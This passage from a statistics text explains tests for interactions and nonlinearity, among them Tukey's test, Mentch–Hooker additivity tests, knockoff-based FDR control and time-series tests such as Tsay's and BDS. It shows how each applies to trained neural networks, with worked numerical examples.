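Statisticians faced a related problem in experiments with one measurement for each combination of two factors. The grid of electricity forecasts from an earlier section has this form. Its outputs were 1, 2 and 3 after a mild day and 2, 4 and 9 after a hot one, and the squared residuals from the best additive fit summed to 7.

In a real experiment, those residuals could come from noise or from interaction. A model with a separate interaction term for every cell would fit the table exactly and leave nothing from which to estimate the noise. Repeating every measurement would solve the problem, but that is not always possible. In 1949, the statistician John Tukey instead proposed testing for a single form of interaction:

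expected output = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + λαᵢβⱼ.

Here μ is the grand mean, and αᵢ and βⱼ are the row and column means minus μ. The only new parameter is λ, which is zero if the table is additive. Estimating λ uses one degree of freedom, or one independent piece of information, and leaves the rest for estimating the noise.

In the demand grid, the row effects are −1.5 and 1.5, and the column effects are −2, −0.5 and 2.5. The estimate of λ is

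Σ αᵢβⱼyᵢⱼ / (Σ αᵢ² × Σ βⱼ²) = 18/(4.5 × 10.5) = 0.38,

where yᵢⱼ is the output in each cell. This one term accounts for 18²/47.25 = 6.86 of the 7, and the remaining 0.14 has one degree of freedom. The ratio of the two is 48, which seems large, but an estimate of the noise from a single degree of freedom is so unreliable that the p-value is 0.09.

For a frozen network, the remaining 0.14 is also part of the interaction, not noise. This part does not have the form αᵢβⱼ, so the p-value measures how well that form fits, not whether the interaction exceeds chance. The test can also miss an interaction entirely. For example, if x₁ and x₂ each take the values −1 and 1, the function x₁x₂ has no row or column effects, so αᵢβⱼ is zero in every cell.

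The estimate of λ can still help us choose an output scale. If λ equals 1/μ, the expected output is (μ + αᵢ)(μ + βⱼ)/μ, and its logarithm is additive. In the demand grid, 1/μ is 0.29, fairly close to the estimate of 0.38. Taking logarithms of the outputs reduces the interaction's share of the variation from 17 to 2 percent.

### The chi-square test for additivity

Mentch and Hooker estimate the errors separately from the residuals, so their test can detect any form of interaction on the grid. It starts from the same residuals:

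rᵢⱼ = output − row mean − column mean + grand mean.

Each residual is a weighted sum of the outputs, so we can write the residuals as r = DV, where V lists the outputs and D is a matrix of weights. The paper prints the grand-mean term of D with a minus sign. This appears to be a misprint, because the paper's formula for the residuals adds the grand mean. The minus sign would change the first residual in the demand grid from 1 to −6.

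The test follows in four steps:

1. Assume that V equals the true values plus normally distributed errors. The covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of each error and the covariance of each pair.
2. If the true values are additive, their residuals are zero. The observed residuals then come only from the errors, so they have a mean of zero and a covariance matrix of DΣDᵀ.
3. Measure the size of the residuals relative to this expected variation: Q = rᵀ(DΣDᵀ)⁻r. The raised minus sign denotes a generalised inverse. An ordinary inverse does not exist, because the residuals in every row and column add up to zero.
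4. Compare Q with a chi-square distribution, which describes a sum of squared independent standard normal variables. For N cells in N₁ rows and N₂ columns, it has N − P degrees of freedom, where P = 1 + (N₁ − 1) + (N₂ − 1).

The demand grid has six cells and P = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, which leaves two degrees of freedom. These correspond to the two mixed differences between neighbouring columns, which equal 1 and 4. We can calculate all six residuals from these two differences.

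To test a pair of inputs while others vary, Mentch and Hooker calculate the residuals separately for each setting of the other inputs. With a two-by-two grid in each of C settings, this tests whether all C mixed differences are zero, with C degrees of freedom. Because the test does not average the differences across settings, interactions of opposite sign cannot cancel.

### How the assumed errors affect the result

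If the cell errors are independent with standard deviation σ, Q is the sum of squared residuals divided by σ². With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is exp(−Q/2). The table shows the test results for the same six outputs under different assumptions about the errors.

| Standard deviation of each cell | Correlation between cells | Q | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 700 | Below 10⁻¹⁵⁰ |
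| 1 | 0 | 7 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 7 | 0.03 |

The interaction accounts for 17 percent of the variation in the grid in every row, but whether it is significant depends on the assumed error. As the error approaches zero, any nonzero residual becomes significant. An interaction a thousand times weaker would also have a p-value of 0.03 if the standard deviation were 0.001 instead of 1. For a frozen network without sampling, the error is exactly zero, so the test only checks whether any residual differs from zero.

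Correlation changes the result because a mixed difference adds two outputs and subtracts two, so an error shared by all four cancels. A standard deviation of 2 gives each cell an error variance of 4, and a correlation of 0.75 means that 3 of this comes from an error common to all six cells. Only the remaining variance of 1 affects the residuals, so the test gives the same result as it would with independent errors and a standard deviation of 1.

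Retraining can produce such shared errors, for instance if one run forecasts slightly higher demand than another in every cell. An analyst who treated the cells as independent would then overlook real interactions. An analyst who assumed a correlation of 0.75 between cells that are really independent could mistake chance variation for an interaction, because the test would give p = 0.03 instead of 0.42. A later section covers errors that are correlated along a time series.

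The safest approach is to calculate the mixed difference within each training run before comparing runs, so that shared errors cancel. For a two-by-two grid, a t-test on these differences is enough. Larger grids require a test of several mixed differences at once, such as Hotelling's T², which also accounts for the uncertainty in a covariance matrix estimated from few runs.

The analyst should also report the size of the interaction and its uncertainty. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the mixed difference of 4 between warm and hot days has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 7.9. If the standard deviation is 2, the interval runs from about −3.8 to 11.8. The second result is not significant, but it is compatible with a large interaction as well as with none.

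The size of an interaction can be informative without a p-value. *A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) gives the H-statistic for all six pairs of inputs to a small network. The largest is 0.18, so the interaction accounts for about 3 percent of the variance in that pair's joint effect. The paper concludes that the network is mainly additive, which is more useful than knowing that the six exact H-statistics differ from zero.

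### Why the theory does not extend to one large network

Mentch and Hooker can estimate Σ because their model is an ensemble of decision trees, each trained on a random subsample of the data. For m trees, each trained on k of n records, the variance of the average prediction at one point is approximately

(k²/n) ζ₁ + (1/m) ζₖ.

ζₖ is the variance between individual trees, and its contribution shrinks as the ensemble grows. ζ₁ measures how much the average tree varies with the single record that all the subsamples share. Its contribution reflects the limited training data, so adding trees does not remove it. Under certain conditions the averages are approximately normal, which justifies using the chi-square distribution.

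In simulations with 250 to 1,000 records and very little noise, the test falsely rejected additivity in 2.0 to 6.5 percent of cases, close to the intended 5 percent, and detected a product interaction in at least 95 percent. For the function x₁x₂ and 500 records, the detection rate fell from 100 percent with a noise standard deviation of 0.05 to 70 percent with 0.25 and 8.5 percent with 0.5. A large p-value is therefore weak evidence of additivity when the data are noisy.

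The test also loses power on grids of more than about 30 points, because a large covariance matrix is hard to estimate. To address this, Mentch and Hooker project the residuals onto a few random directions, repeat this many times and average the p-values. This raised the power in the noisiest case from 8.5 to 31 percent. However, their threshold for the average assumes that p-values from different projections are nearly independent, although all of them come from the same ensemble. With 1,000 projections, an average as high as 0.48 counts as significant. False rejections stayed below 7 percent in the main simulations, but this may be partly because the variance was overestimated, which makes the test reject less often.

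A large network is a single learner, usually trained once on all the data. It has no averaging over subsamples to make its outputs approximately normal, and no separately trained members from which to estimate Σ. Mentch and Hooker used 12,500 trees in many of their simulations, and training that many large language models is infeasible. Training a few networks with different seeds shows how much the result varies with the seed, but not how it depends on the training data.

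An ensemble of small networks trained on subsamples could in principle meet the conditions, but the test would then describe the ensemble rather than the network the analyst wants to explain. *iLOCO* (2025) has the same limitation. It gives confidence intervals for interactions in any type of model without assuming a particular data distribution, but its fast version relies on ensembles of models trained on small random parts of the data.

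Even a valid test on a random forest may not establish that an interaction exists in the real world. Mentch and Hooker (2021) point out in *Bridging Breiman's Brook* that the theory behind such tests describes variation around the forest's expected prediction, which may differ from the true relationship. If the forest is biased, a significant interaction may be a product of the algorithm. They also found little statistical work on deep learning at the time, and the studies they knew of covered shallow networks and largely ignored how training sets the weights.

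### Searching many pairs

A 100-word text has 4,950 pairs of words. If none of them interact and all the tests are valid and independent, about 248 pairs will still have p-values below 0.05, and the smallest p-value will typically be about 0.0001.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.00001. This limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false discovery, to 5 percent, but it misses many weaker interactions. Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) is less strict. The FDR is the expected share of discoveries that are false, so an FDR of 10 percent allows about two false interactions in a list of 20.

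The usual way to control the FDR is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times q/m, where q is the target FDR, and accepts all the results up to that one. For example, with p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.028, 0.2 and 0.6 and a target of 5 percent, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The procedure therefore accepts the first three results, while Bonferroni would accept only the first.

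Testing groups before their members can reduce the number of tests. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) arranges the units in a layer of a trained network into nested clusters and tests a smaller cluster only after rejecting the null hypothesis for the larger one that contains it. This controls the family-wise error rate if each p-value is valid and the analyst fixes the clusters before calculating any p-values. The paper applies the method to a network that predicts activity from DNA sequences, but it tests whether units carry information, not whether inputs interact. If the method were adapted to interactions, effects of opposite sign could cancel within a group.

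### DeepROCK and knockoffs

All these corrections need valid p-values, which Chen, Noble and Lu (2023), in *DeepROCK*, considered unavailable for interactions in neural networks. They control the FDR by adding artificial inputs that are known to be irrelevant, and counting how often pairs containing them score highly:

1. Generate a knockoff for each input. Knockoffs must carry no information about the outcome beyond what the original inputs provide, and exchanging any inputs with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged.
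2. Train a feedforward network on the original inputs and the knockoffs together. Its first layer connects each input and its knockoff to the same unit with equal starting weights, so that they compete during training.
3. Score every pair, including those with knockoffs, using either the weights or second derivatives.
4. Choose the cutoff at which the estimated FDR reaches the target.

Suppose 100 pairs of original inputs score above a cutoff, along with 30 pairs that contain one knockoff and 10 that contain two. The estimated number of false original pairs is 30 − 10 = 20, or 20 percent of the 100 original pairs. We subtract because each original pair has two counterparts with one knockoff and one counterpart with two. If chance alone put 20 original pairs above the cutoff, we would expect 40 pairs with one knockoff and 20 with two, and 40 − 20 gives the right number. The formula in the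 paper divides by all 140 pairs above the cutoff, which would give 14 percent.

Existing interaction scores did not control the FDR when Chen and colleagues used them directly. They attribute this to main effects, because two inputs with strong main effects tend to receive a high interaction score even if they do not interact. Pairs with knockoffs do not reproduce this error, because knockoffs have no main effects. Chen and colleagues therefore divide each pair's score by the geometric mean of the two inputs' individual scores. In simulations with ten functions, 30 inputs and a target FDR of 20 percent, this kept the FDR well below the target, but they do not prove that the correction controls the FDR in general.

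Chen and colleagues also applied DeepROCK to 7,809 DNA segments from fruit fly embryos, with a target false discovery rate of 10 percent. One version found 17 interactions between proteins that bind to DNA. Nine were on a list of well-known interactions, and three more were confirmed in a database. They attribute the other five to chains in which A interacts with B and B with C, so that the pair A and C may also score highly. Such a pair is still a false discovery unless A and C interact themselves. If all five are false, they make up 29 percent of the discoveries, although some may be real interactions that nobody has yet confirmed.

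DeepROCK assumes independent samples and valid knockoffs, and handles only feedforward networks and pairwise interactions. It also trains a new network rather than testing an existing one. Knockoffs for text would be especially difficult to construct, because swapping any words with their knockoffs would have to produce equally plausible sentences. For hourly temperatures, a knockoff would have to be almost identical to the original reading, and so hard to distinguish from it.

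*Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (2024) extends the approach to other kinds of models. Its method, Diamond, removes main effects from the interaction scores before choosing the cutoff, but it also trains the model on knockoffs.

### Testing after fitting an additive model

A test can also be too optimistic if the analyst uses the same data to choose the model and to test it. *Reluctant Interaction Inference after Additive Modeling* (Huang, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) considers an analyst who first fits a sparse additive model to select inputs with useful main effects, then tests whether adding a product xⱼxₖ improves the model. An ordinary test treats the selected main effects as if the analyst had chosen them in advance. In a simulation, the resulting p-values did not have the uniform distribution that valid p-values have under the null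 hypothesis.

Data splitting avoids this by selecting the main effects on one part of the data and testing the interaction on the rest, but it leaves less data for each step. Huang and colleagues use selective inference, which calculates the p-value from the distribution of the test statistic given the selection that occurred. Adding a little random noise to the selection step makes this distribution tractable. This method can use the full dataset for the test, and it gave narrower confidence intervals than data splitting in the simulation.

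The method assumes independent normal errors with equal variance and tests only products of two inputs. It also tests for interactions in measured outcomes, not in a trained network. The same selection problem arises when an analyst uses a network to find promising pairs. If there are enough sentences, the simplest solution is to search for pairs in one half of the sentences and test them in the other half.

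### Gaussian-process tests

Wiecha, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis Testing for Nonlinear and Interactive Effects Using Additive Gaussian Processes*, also test measured outcomes, but allow smooth interactions of any shape. Their model is

y = Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + noise,

where each function comes from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A parameter δ sets the variance of the interaction being tested, so δ = 0 removes it. The test fits the model without that interaction and measures how closely the residuals match the patterns that the interaction could produce. It then compares the result with an approximate chi-square distribution.

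Wiecha and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which x₁ and x₂ affected the outcome only through their product. They accepted a false-positive rate of 10 percent.

| Test | Records | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction of x₁ and x₂ | 100 | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Interaction of x₁ and x₂ | 300 | 9.8% | 100% |
| Any pairwise interaction | 100 | 12.7% | 47.8% |
| Any pairwise interaction | 300 | 11.2% | 98.9% |

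Naming the pair in advance roughly doubled the power with 100 records. Ordinary linear regression with a product term also detected the interaction every time, because the true interaction was a product. This simulation therefore does not show the benefit of allowing other shapes.

The test assumes that errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and that there are no interactions among three or more inputs. Its method for separating main effects from interactions also assumes that the inputs are independent, which adjacent words or sensor readings rarely are.

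Wiecha and colleagues used the method to study obesity and metals in well water across 1,693 census tracts in North Carolina, after adding a term for spatially correlated errors. The two significant interactions involving metals were between arsenic and lead (p = 0.044) and between arsenic and median income (p = 0.035). Neither p-value is below 0.025, the Bonferroni threshold for just two tests at the 0.05 level. The arsenic and income result also relies on extrapolation, because no tract had both high arsenic and high income.

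## Applying time-series tests for nonlinearity

Most of the tests in the previous section assume independent records. Econometricians have developed other tests for a single long series, such as monthly exchange rates. These usually start from a linear autoregression, which predicts each value from a weighted sum of the p values before it, known as its lags:

y_t = b₀ + b₁y_(t−1) + … + b_p y_(t−p) + ε_t.

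Here ε_t is a random error. The null hypothesis is linearity in mean, meaning that the expected value of y_t given the lags is a weighted sum of this kind.

Linearity in mean is stricter than additivity, which allows curved effects. A test can therefore reject linearity decisively without providing any evidence that two lags interact.

### The neural network test

Lee, White and Granger (1993), in *Testing for neglected nonlinearity in time series models*, study a test that checks whether adding hidden units to a linear autoregression would improve it. The analyst does not have to train a network:

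1. Fit the linear autoregression by least squares and keep the residuals.
2. Rescale the data to lie between 0 and 1, and draw random weights between −2 and 2 for each of q hidden units. Each unit applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), to a weighted sum z of the lags and a constant.
3. Compute the principal components of the units' outputs, which are uncorrelated weighted sums that capture as much of their variation as possible. Discard the first component and keep the next two or three.
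4. Regress the residuals on the lags and the retained components. Record R², the share of the residuals' variation that this regression explains.
5. Multiply R² by the number of observations, T. Compare the result with a chi-square distribution that has one degree of freedom for each retained component.

Least squares has already removed everything the lags can predict linearly, so the lags alone cannot explain any of the residuals. The second regression still includes the lags because the components correlate with them, and the test needs the part of each component that is not linear in the lags. The first component is usually almost a linear function of the lags, so an R version of the test, documented in Trapletti's *White Neural Network Test for Nonlinearity*, also omits it.

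Suppose a series has 500 observations, the analyst keeps two components, and R² is 0.03. The statistic is 500 × 0.03 = 15. With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is exp(−15/2), or about 0.0006. With 100 observations and the same R², the statistic would be 3 and the p-value 0.22.

The test does not identify which lags are responsible for a rejection, because every hidden unit combines all the lags with random weights and each component combines all the hidden units.

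### Tests that add polynomial terms

Four other tests also check whether extra terms would improve a linear autoregression, but the terms are powers and products instead of random hidden units.

Keenan's test adds one term, the square of the linear forecast. If the forecast is 0.4y_(t−1) − 0.3y_(t−2), its square is

0.16y²_(t−1) − 0.24y_(t−1)y_(t−2) + 0.09y²_(t−2).

The squared forecast combines the two squared lags and their product in fixed proportions, so a rejection could come from curvature in either lag or from an interaction between them. Keenan's test can also miss an interaction between inputs that have no linear effects, as can Tukey's test for a two-way table, on which Keenan modelled it. If y_t depends only on the product of two lags, the linear forecast may be nearly constant, in which case its square is too.

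Ramsey's RESET test also adds higher powers of the forecast, such as its cube and fourth power. These terms allow more complicated curves, but the individual lags still appear only in fixed combinations.

Tsay's test gives every square and every product of two different lags its own coefficient. With five lags, there are five squares and ten products. The standard version tests all 15 coefficients together, so a rejection shows only that the series is nonlinear. To test whether a specific pair of lags interacts, an analyst can keep the squares in the model and test the coefficient of y_(t−1)y_(t−2) alone. The squares must stay in because the lags are correlated. If the series is normally distributed and neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.6, the correlation between y²_(t−1) and y_(t−1)y_(t−2) is 0.73. An analyst who left out the squares could easily mistake curvature in a single lag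 for an interaction.

Teräsvirta's test replaces the random hidden units with a polynomial approximation of the network, its Taylor expansion. The usual version adds all second- and third-order terms, or 50 terms for five lags. An analyst can test whether two lags interact by testing all the terms that contain both, including y²_(t−1)y_(t−2). The result does not depend on random draws, but with many lags, a short series has too few observations to estimate all the coefficients reliably.

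Analysts who test every pair also need to correct for multiple testing. A significant product term is evidence of interaction only if the squares and other single-lag terms describe the main effects well. Otherwise, the product term may capture part of a main effect's curvature that those terms miss.

### Squared residuals and independence

The McLeod–Li test checks for correlation over time in the squared residuals of a linear model. If large errors tend to follow large errors, their squares are correlated even when the errors themselves are not. Some nonlinear processes produce this pattern, but so does a linear process whose variance changes between calm and volatile periods. One common form of this changing variance is called autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity (ARCH). The test may therefore reject even when a linear model gives the best forecast of the mean.

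The BDS test, named after Brock, Dechert and Scheinkman, is broader still. Its null hypothesis is that the values are independent and all have the same distribution. The test counts how often two stretches of the series resemble each other. Suppose 30 percent of pairs of single values lie within a chosen distance of each other. If the values were independent, about 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3) of pairs of two-value stretches would be that close at both positions. A share of 12 percent would suggest some kind of dependence in the series.

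The BDS test can reject because of purely linear dependence. With enough data, it will reject for the series y_t = 0.6y_(t−1) + ε_t, which is linear. Analysts therefore apply the test to the residuals of a fitted linear model. A rejection can still come from linear dependence that the model missed, from changing variance or from nonlinearity in the mean.

### How the tests compare

Lee, White and Granger simulated linear and nonlinear series with 50, 100 or 200 values, repeating each simulation 1,000 times. They used 6,000 simulated linear series to set the thresholds so that each test would reject linearity for about 5 percent of linear series. The table shows the percentage of rejections for series of 200 values. In the second column, y is the previous value. White's information matrix test, in the last column, is a general check for a badly specified model. It tests whether the derivatives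 of the model's likelihood are correlated over time.

| Series | Value before adding noise | Neural network | Tsay | RESET | Information matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.6y | 5.2 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Threshold | 0.9y if y is between −1 and 1, otherwise −0.3y | 79.8 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| Sign | 1 if y is positive, −1 if negative | 98.9 | 15.0 | 32.7 | 12.1 |
| Saturating | 0.7a/(a + 2), where a is y without its sign | 20.4 | 23.8 | 26.2 | 5.5 |
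| Bilinear | 0.7y times the random error from two steps earlier | 58.0 | 39.3 | 40.2 | 99.5 |

The neural network test is far better than the others on the threshold and sign series. In both series, the function's output changes sign when y does. Because y² is the same for y and −y, it is uncorrelated with such a function when the series is symmetric around zero. With one lag, Tsay's test adds only y², so it rejects linearity for the threshold series no more often than for the linear one.

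When the nonlinearity consists of squares and products, Tsay's test has a small advantage over the neural network test. On three more nonlinear series, tested with two lags, it rejected linearity 99.2, 98.8 and 89.8 percent of the time, compared with 98.1, 94.2 and 85.8 percent for the neural network test. It also did better on a weak relationship between two series, y_t = x_t² plus noise, where the variance of x_t² was about 2 percent of the noise variance. Tsay's test rejected linearity in 42 of 100 simulations, and the neural network test in 30.

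The McLeod–Li test rejected linearity 90.2 percent of the time for the bilinear series, but only 23.0 percent of the time for y_t = x_t² plus noise, even when the noise was small. The neural network test and Tsay's test always detected the nonlinearity in that relationship. Lee, White and Granger conclude that no test was best in every case.

For an analyst interested in interactions, the design of the series matters more than the ranking of the tests. The threshold, sign and saturating series each depend on a single lag, so they contain no interaction between lags. The 98.9 percent rejection rate for the sign series is excellent for a test of linearity, but it would be a false-positive rate for anyone who read a rejection as evidence of interaction.

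### The number of hidden units

Averaging over 1,000 simulations hides a second source of chance, the random weights. When Lee, White and Granger tested changes in the US three-month interest rate with five sets of random weights, the p-values ranged from 0.001 to 0.243. For changes in unemployment, they ranged from 0.070 to 0.975. Lee, White and Granger therefore recommend drawing the weights several times and applying a Bonferroni correction. The simplest form of this correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of draws, which for unemployment gives 5 × 0.070 = 0.35.

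Twenty years later, in *Testing for Neglected Nonlinearity Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2013), Lee, Xi and Zhang proposed the simpler remedy of using 1,000 hidden units instead of 20 while still keeping only three components. They generated one linear sample of 200 observations and tested it with 100 sets of random weights. With 20 units, the p-values ranged from 0.08 to 0.67, and three were below 0.10. With 1,000 units, they ranged from 0.28 to 0.46.

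They also tested five monthly US economic series from 1990 to 2011, with 20 sets of weights for each. For the money supply, 8 of the 20 tests rejected linearity at the 10 percent level with 20 units, and all 20 did with 1,000 units. Results for the interest rate were still mixed with 1,000 units, where 17 of the 20 tests rejected linearity. With 2,000 units, 19 did.

More hidden units make repeated tests of the same data agree, but they hardly change how often the test is right across many datasets. For the sign series, Lee, Xi and Zhang found rejection rates of 81.2 percent with 20 units and 83.5 percent with 1,000. The extra units are still worth using because an analyst with real data has only one sample, and the conclusion should not depend on the random seed. The R version that Trapletti documents uses only 10 units by default.

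The same study also simulated a true interaction between two inputs. At a 5 percent significance level, when the inputs were uncorrelated, the test rejected linearity only 11.2 percent of the time with 20 units and 8.2 percent with 1,000. When the inputs had a correlation of 0.7, the rates were 24.4 and 26.1 percent. The test can therefore easily miss an interaction in 200 noisy observations. Lee, Xi and Zhang compared only versions of the neural network test in these simulations, so their results do not show whether adding the product of the inputs directly would have worked better.

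### Testing additivity instead of linearity

Chen, Liu and Tsay (1995), in *Additivity Tests for Nonlinear Autoregression*, address the question of interaction more directly by changing the null hypothesis. Their null model gives each lag its own curve:

y_t = f₁(y_(t−1)) + … + f_p(y_(t−p)) + ε_t.

The threshold, sign and saturating series all satisfy this model, so a valid test of additivity should reject them only at its false-positive rate. A rejection is evidence that at least two lags interact.

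A simple test of this kind fits the curves first and then checks whether products of different lags explain the residuals. The analyst must also remove from each product whatever separate curves in the two lags can explain. For neighbouring lags, that can be nearly everything. If two lags are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation ρ, the share of their product's variance that no additive function can reproduce is

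((1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²))².

When two lags have a correlation of 0.6, 22 percent of the variance remains. At 0.95, which is common in hourly temperatures or daily prices, only 0.3 percent remains. Detecting an interaction between lags this correlated requires a very long series or very little noise, however strong the interaction is in the underlying formula.

Threshold models offer another way to test a specific interaction. Armillotta and Fokianos (2023), in *Nonlinear Network Autoregression*, study many series connected in a network, which here means a graph and not a neural network. An example is the number of disease cases in neighbouring districts. One of their models predicts a district's cases from its own previous count, Y, and the average previous count of its neighbours, X:

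β₀ + β₁X + β₂Y + (α₀ + α₁X + α₂Y) × I(X ≤ γ).

The indicator I(X ≤ γ) is 1 when X is at or below the threshold γ and 0 otherwise. If all three α coefficients are zero, the model is linear. If only α₀ or α₁ differs from zero, the effect of X has a jump or a bend, but the model is still additive. Only α₂ makes the effect of Y depend on X. Testing for an interaction therefore requires a separate test of α₂, with α₀ and α₁ left in the model.

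Such tests have the same problem as the hidden units' random weights. If the α coefficients are zero, γ has no effect on the predictions, so it cannot be estimated from the data. Armillotta and Fokianos calculate the test statistic over a range of γ values and use the largest statistic. The ordinary chi-square distribution would give p-values that are too small for this maximum, so they use an upper bound on the p-value or a bootstrap, which simulates the maximum's distribution.

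The table summarises what each test can establish about interactions between lags.

| Test | What it examines | Can it identify an interacting pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Random hidden units | No |
| Keenan, RESET | Powers of the linear forecast | No |
| Tsay | Squares and products of lags | Yes, by testing one product with the squares included |
| Teräsvirta | Second- and third-order terms | Yes, by testing the terms that contain both lags |
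| McLeod–Li | Correlation among squared residuals | No |
| BDS | Any departure from independence | No |
| Additivity test | What separate curves cannot explain | Yes, if it tests one pair at a time |

### Surrogate data

All these tests except BDS look for a particular kind of pattern. Surrogate data let the analyst choose any statistic and find its distribution by simulation. Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992), in *Testing for Nonlinearity in Time Series*, introduced the method, which creates artificial series with the same linear properties as the observed one. The phase-randomised version works as follows:

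1. Use a Fourier transform to write the observed series as a sum of waves with different frequencies. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its height, and a phase, which is its position in time.
2. Keep every amplitude, but replace each phase with a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees.
3. Add the waves together again. The result is one surrogate series.
4. Repeat the last two steps to produce, for example, 99 surrogates.
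5. Calculate the chosen statistic for the observed series and for every surrogate. The p-value is again (b + 1)/(B + 1), where b is the number of the B surrogates with a value at least as extreme as the observed one.

Surrogates made by randomising a series' Fourier phases and keeping its amplitudes can reveal nonlinearity because the amplitudes determine the autocorrelations, the correlations between values a given number of steps apart. The mean and the autocorrelations completely describe a stationary linear process with normally distributed errors. The phases of such a process are already random, so the observed series should look like another surrogate. In a nonlinear process, the phases may be related to each other, and randomising them destroys the relationship.

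One useful statistic is the average of (y_t − y_(t−1))³, which measures whether a series rises differently from how it falls. A series that repeats 0, 1, 2, 3 has three steps of 1 followed by a drop of 3, so the average is (1 + 1 + 1 − 27)/4 = −6. The reversed series gives 6. Linear processes with normal errors have the same statistical properties forwards and backwards, so the surrogates' values scatter around zero. If the observed value is further from zero than all 99 surrogate values, the p-value is 0.01.

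The statistic can also be how much better a small neural network forecasts held-out values than a linear autoregression does. An analyst could train and compare both models on the observed series, then do the same on each surrogate. This requires 100 training runs, so it is practical only for small models. The test shows whether networks trained this way can exploit nonlinear structure in the series.

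A rejection means only that some part of the null hypothesis is false. The surrogates are approximately normally distributed, so the test may also reject the null hypothesis for a linear series with strongly skewed errors. Analysts often reduce this problem by adjusting the surrogates to contain the same values as the original series in a different order. No version of the test distinguishes curved main effects from interactions, because a linear process has neither.

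### What a rejection describes

An analyst with a trained forecasting network can run these tests on four series: the raw data, the residuals of a linear model, the network's forecast errors, and a series the network generates. The result means something different for each series, even if the calculation is the same.

#### The raw series and linear residuals

Tests on the raw series concern the process that produced the data. Most of them start by fitting a linear autoregression, so testing the residuals of a separately fitted linear model is similar, but the conclusion then also depends on that model. If the model omits a relevant lag or an outside influence, the residuals may contain structure that a better linear model would have removed. Changes in the series over time and dependent errors can also cause false rejections, as the next section explains.

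Besher, Panja and colleagues (2025), in *Neural ARFIMA model for forecasting BRIC exchange rates with long memory*, applied tests in both places. They forecast the exchange rates of Brazil, Russia, India and China against the US dollar in two stages. The first stage is ARFIMA, a linear model for series in which shocks fade very slowly, with economic variables such as oil price growth as extra inputs. The second is a small neural network that receives past exchange rates, the first model's residuals and the economic variables.

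Before training the networks, they applied the Teräsvirta and BDS tests to the residuals of the linear stage. Both tests rejected at the 5 percent level for all four countries and all six forecast horizons, from one month to four years. These 24 results are less independent than they seem, because the training sets for different horizons differ only in their end dates and so share most of their observations.

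Besher and colleagues interpret both rejections as evidence of nonlinearity. That is reasonable for the Teräsvirta test if its other assumptions hold, but the BDS test would also reject if the linear stage had left some linear dependence behind. That could plausibly have happened here, because the estimates of the parameter that controls how slowly shocks fade were between 0.489 and 0.499, very close to the model's upper limit of 0.5, and the limit may have prevented a better linear fit.

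For India, the conclusion depends on the test and on whether it is applied to the raw exchange rate or the residuals. Besher and colleagues classified the raw exchange rate as linear using Keenan's and Tsay's tests, but the Teräsvirta test on the residuals rejected linearity at every horizon, with p-values below 0.001. They still attribute their method's weaker results for India, where it was the best model at only three of six horizons, to the linearity of the exchange rate. The test results could all be correct, since the tests add different terms and start from different linear models, but they do not justify calling the series simply "linear" or "nonlinear".

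None of these tests describes the function the networks learned. The residuals were computed before the networks were trained, so the p-values would be the same even if the networks had learned a purely linear function. To find out whether the effect of oil prices on the forecast depends on the previous exchange rate, an analyst would have to change both inputs and compute the mixed difference of the forecasts. The final forecast is an average over 1,000 networks, so its mixed difference is the average of the networks' mixed differences.

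#### Forecast errors

A trained network's errors depend on what it learned, but they are easy to misread. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two lags, and the true process is either their product plus noise or noise alone. The network has learned either the product or a constant forecast of 0. For each case, the table shows the actual value minus the forecast, and the result to expect from a test that can detect products, given enough data.

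| True process | Network's forecast | Forecast error | Expected result | Does the network interact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ + noise | x₁x₂ | noise | No rejection | Yes |
| x₁x₂ + noise | 0 | x₁x₂ + noise | Rejection | No |
| noise | x₁x₂ | noise − x₁x₂ | Rejection | Yes |
| noise | 0 | noise | No rejection | No |

A nonlinearity test on a network's forecast errors rejects both when the network missed an interaction in the data and when it learned one that isn't there. It does not reject when the network has learned a real interaction perfectly. The test can therefore show whether a network has left predictable structure in the data, but not whether it uses interactions.

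The errors should come from held-out data, because a large network can fit part of the noise and make its training errors look unusually small or regular. The chi-square distribution in the neural network test also accounts only for estimating a linear model's coefficients, not for training a network.

#### Series that the network generates

The remaining option is to generate the series with the network itself. The analyst starts with a few values, adds random noise to the network's forecast, feeds the result back as the newest input, and repeats this until the series is long enough. Without the noise, the series might settle at a constant value and leave nothing to test. The analyst can draw noise that is independent and has constant variance, as the tests assume.

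A rejection of linearity is now a finding about the network, since the forecast function is the only possible source of nonlinearity in the mean. Tsay's test could also identify an interacting pair of lags. A failure to reject linearity applies only to the values that the series took.

The p-value is not very informative here, because the analyst decides how long the series is. Any nonlinearity that the test can detect will become significant if the series is long enough, so R² is more useful.

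There is also little reason to add noise to a network's output and then use a statistical test to detect nonlinearity despite the noise. An analyst with access to the network can choose the inputs and measure interactions in the forecasts directly, using the mixed differences and factorial grids described earlier.

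## What goes wrong when the series is not stationary or its errors are dependent

Time-series tests pool observations from different times, which makes sense only if the series follows the same rules throughout. Most also assume that successive errors are independent. If either assumption fails, a test can reject linearity even when the process is linear at every moment.

### Strict and weak stationarity

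A series is strictly stationary if, for any times t₁, …, t_k and any shift h, the values at t₁, …, t_k have the same joint distribution as the values at t₁ + h, …, t_k + h.
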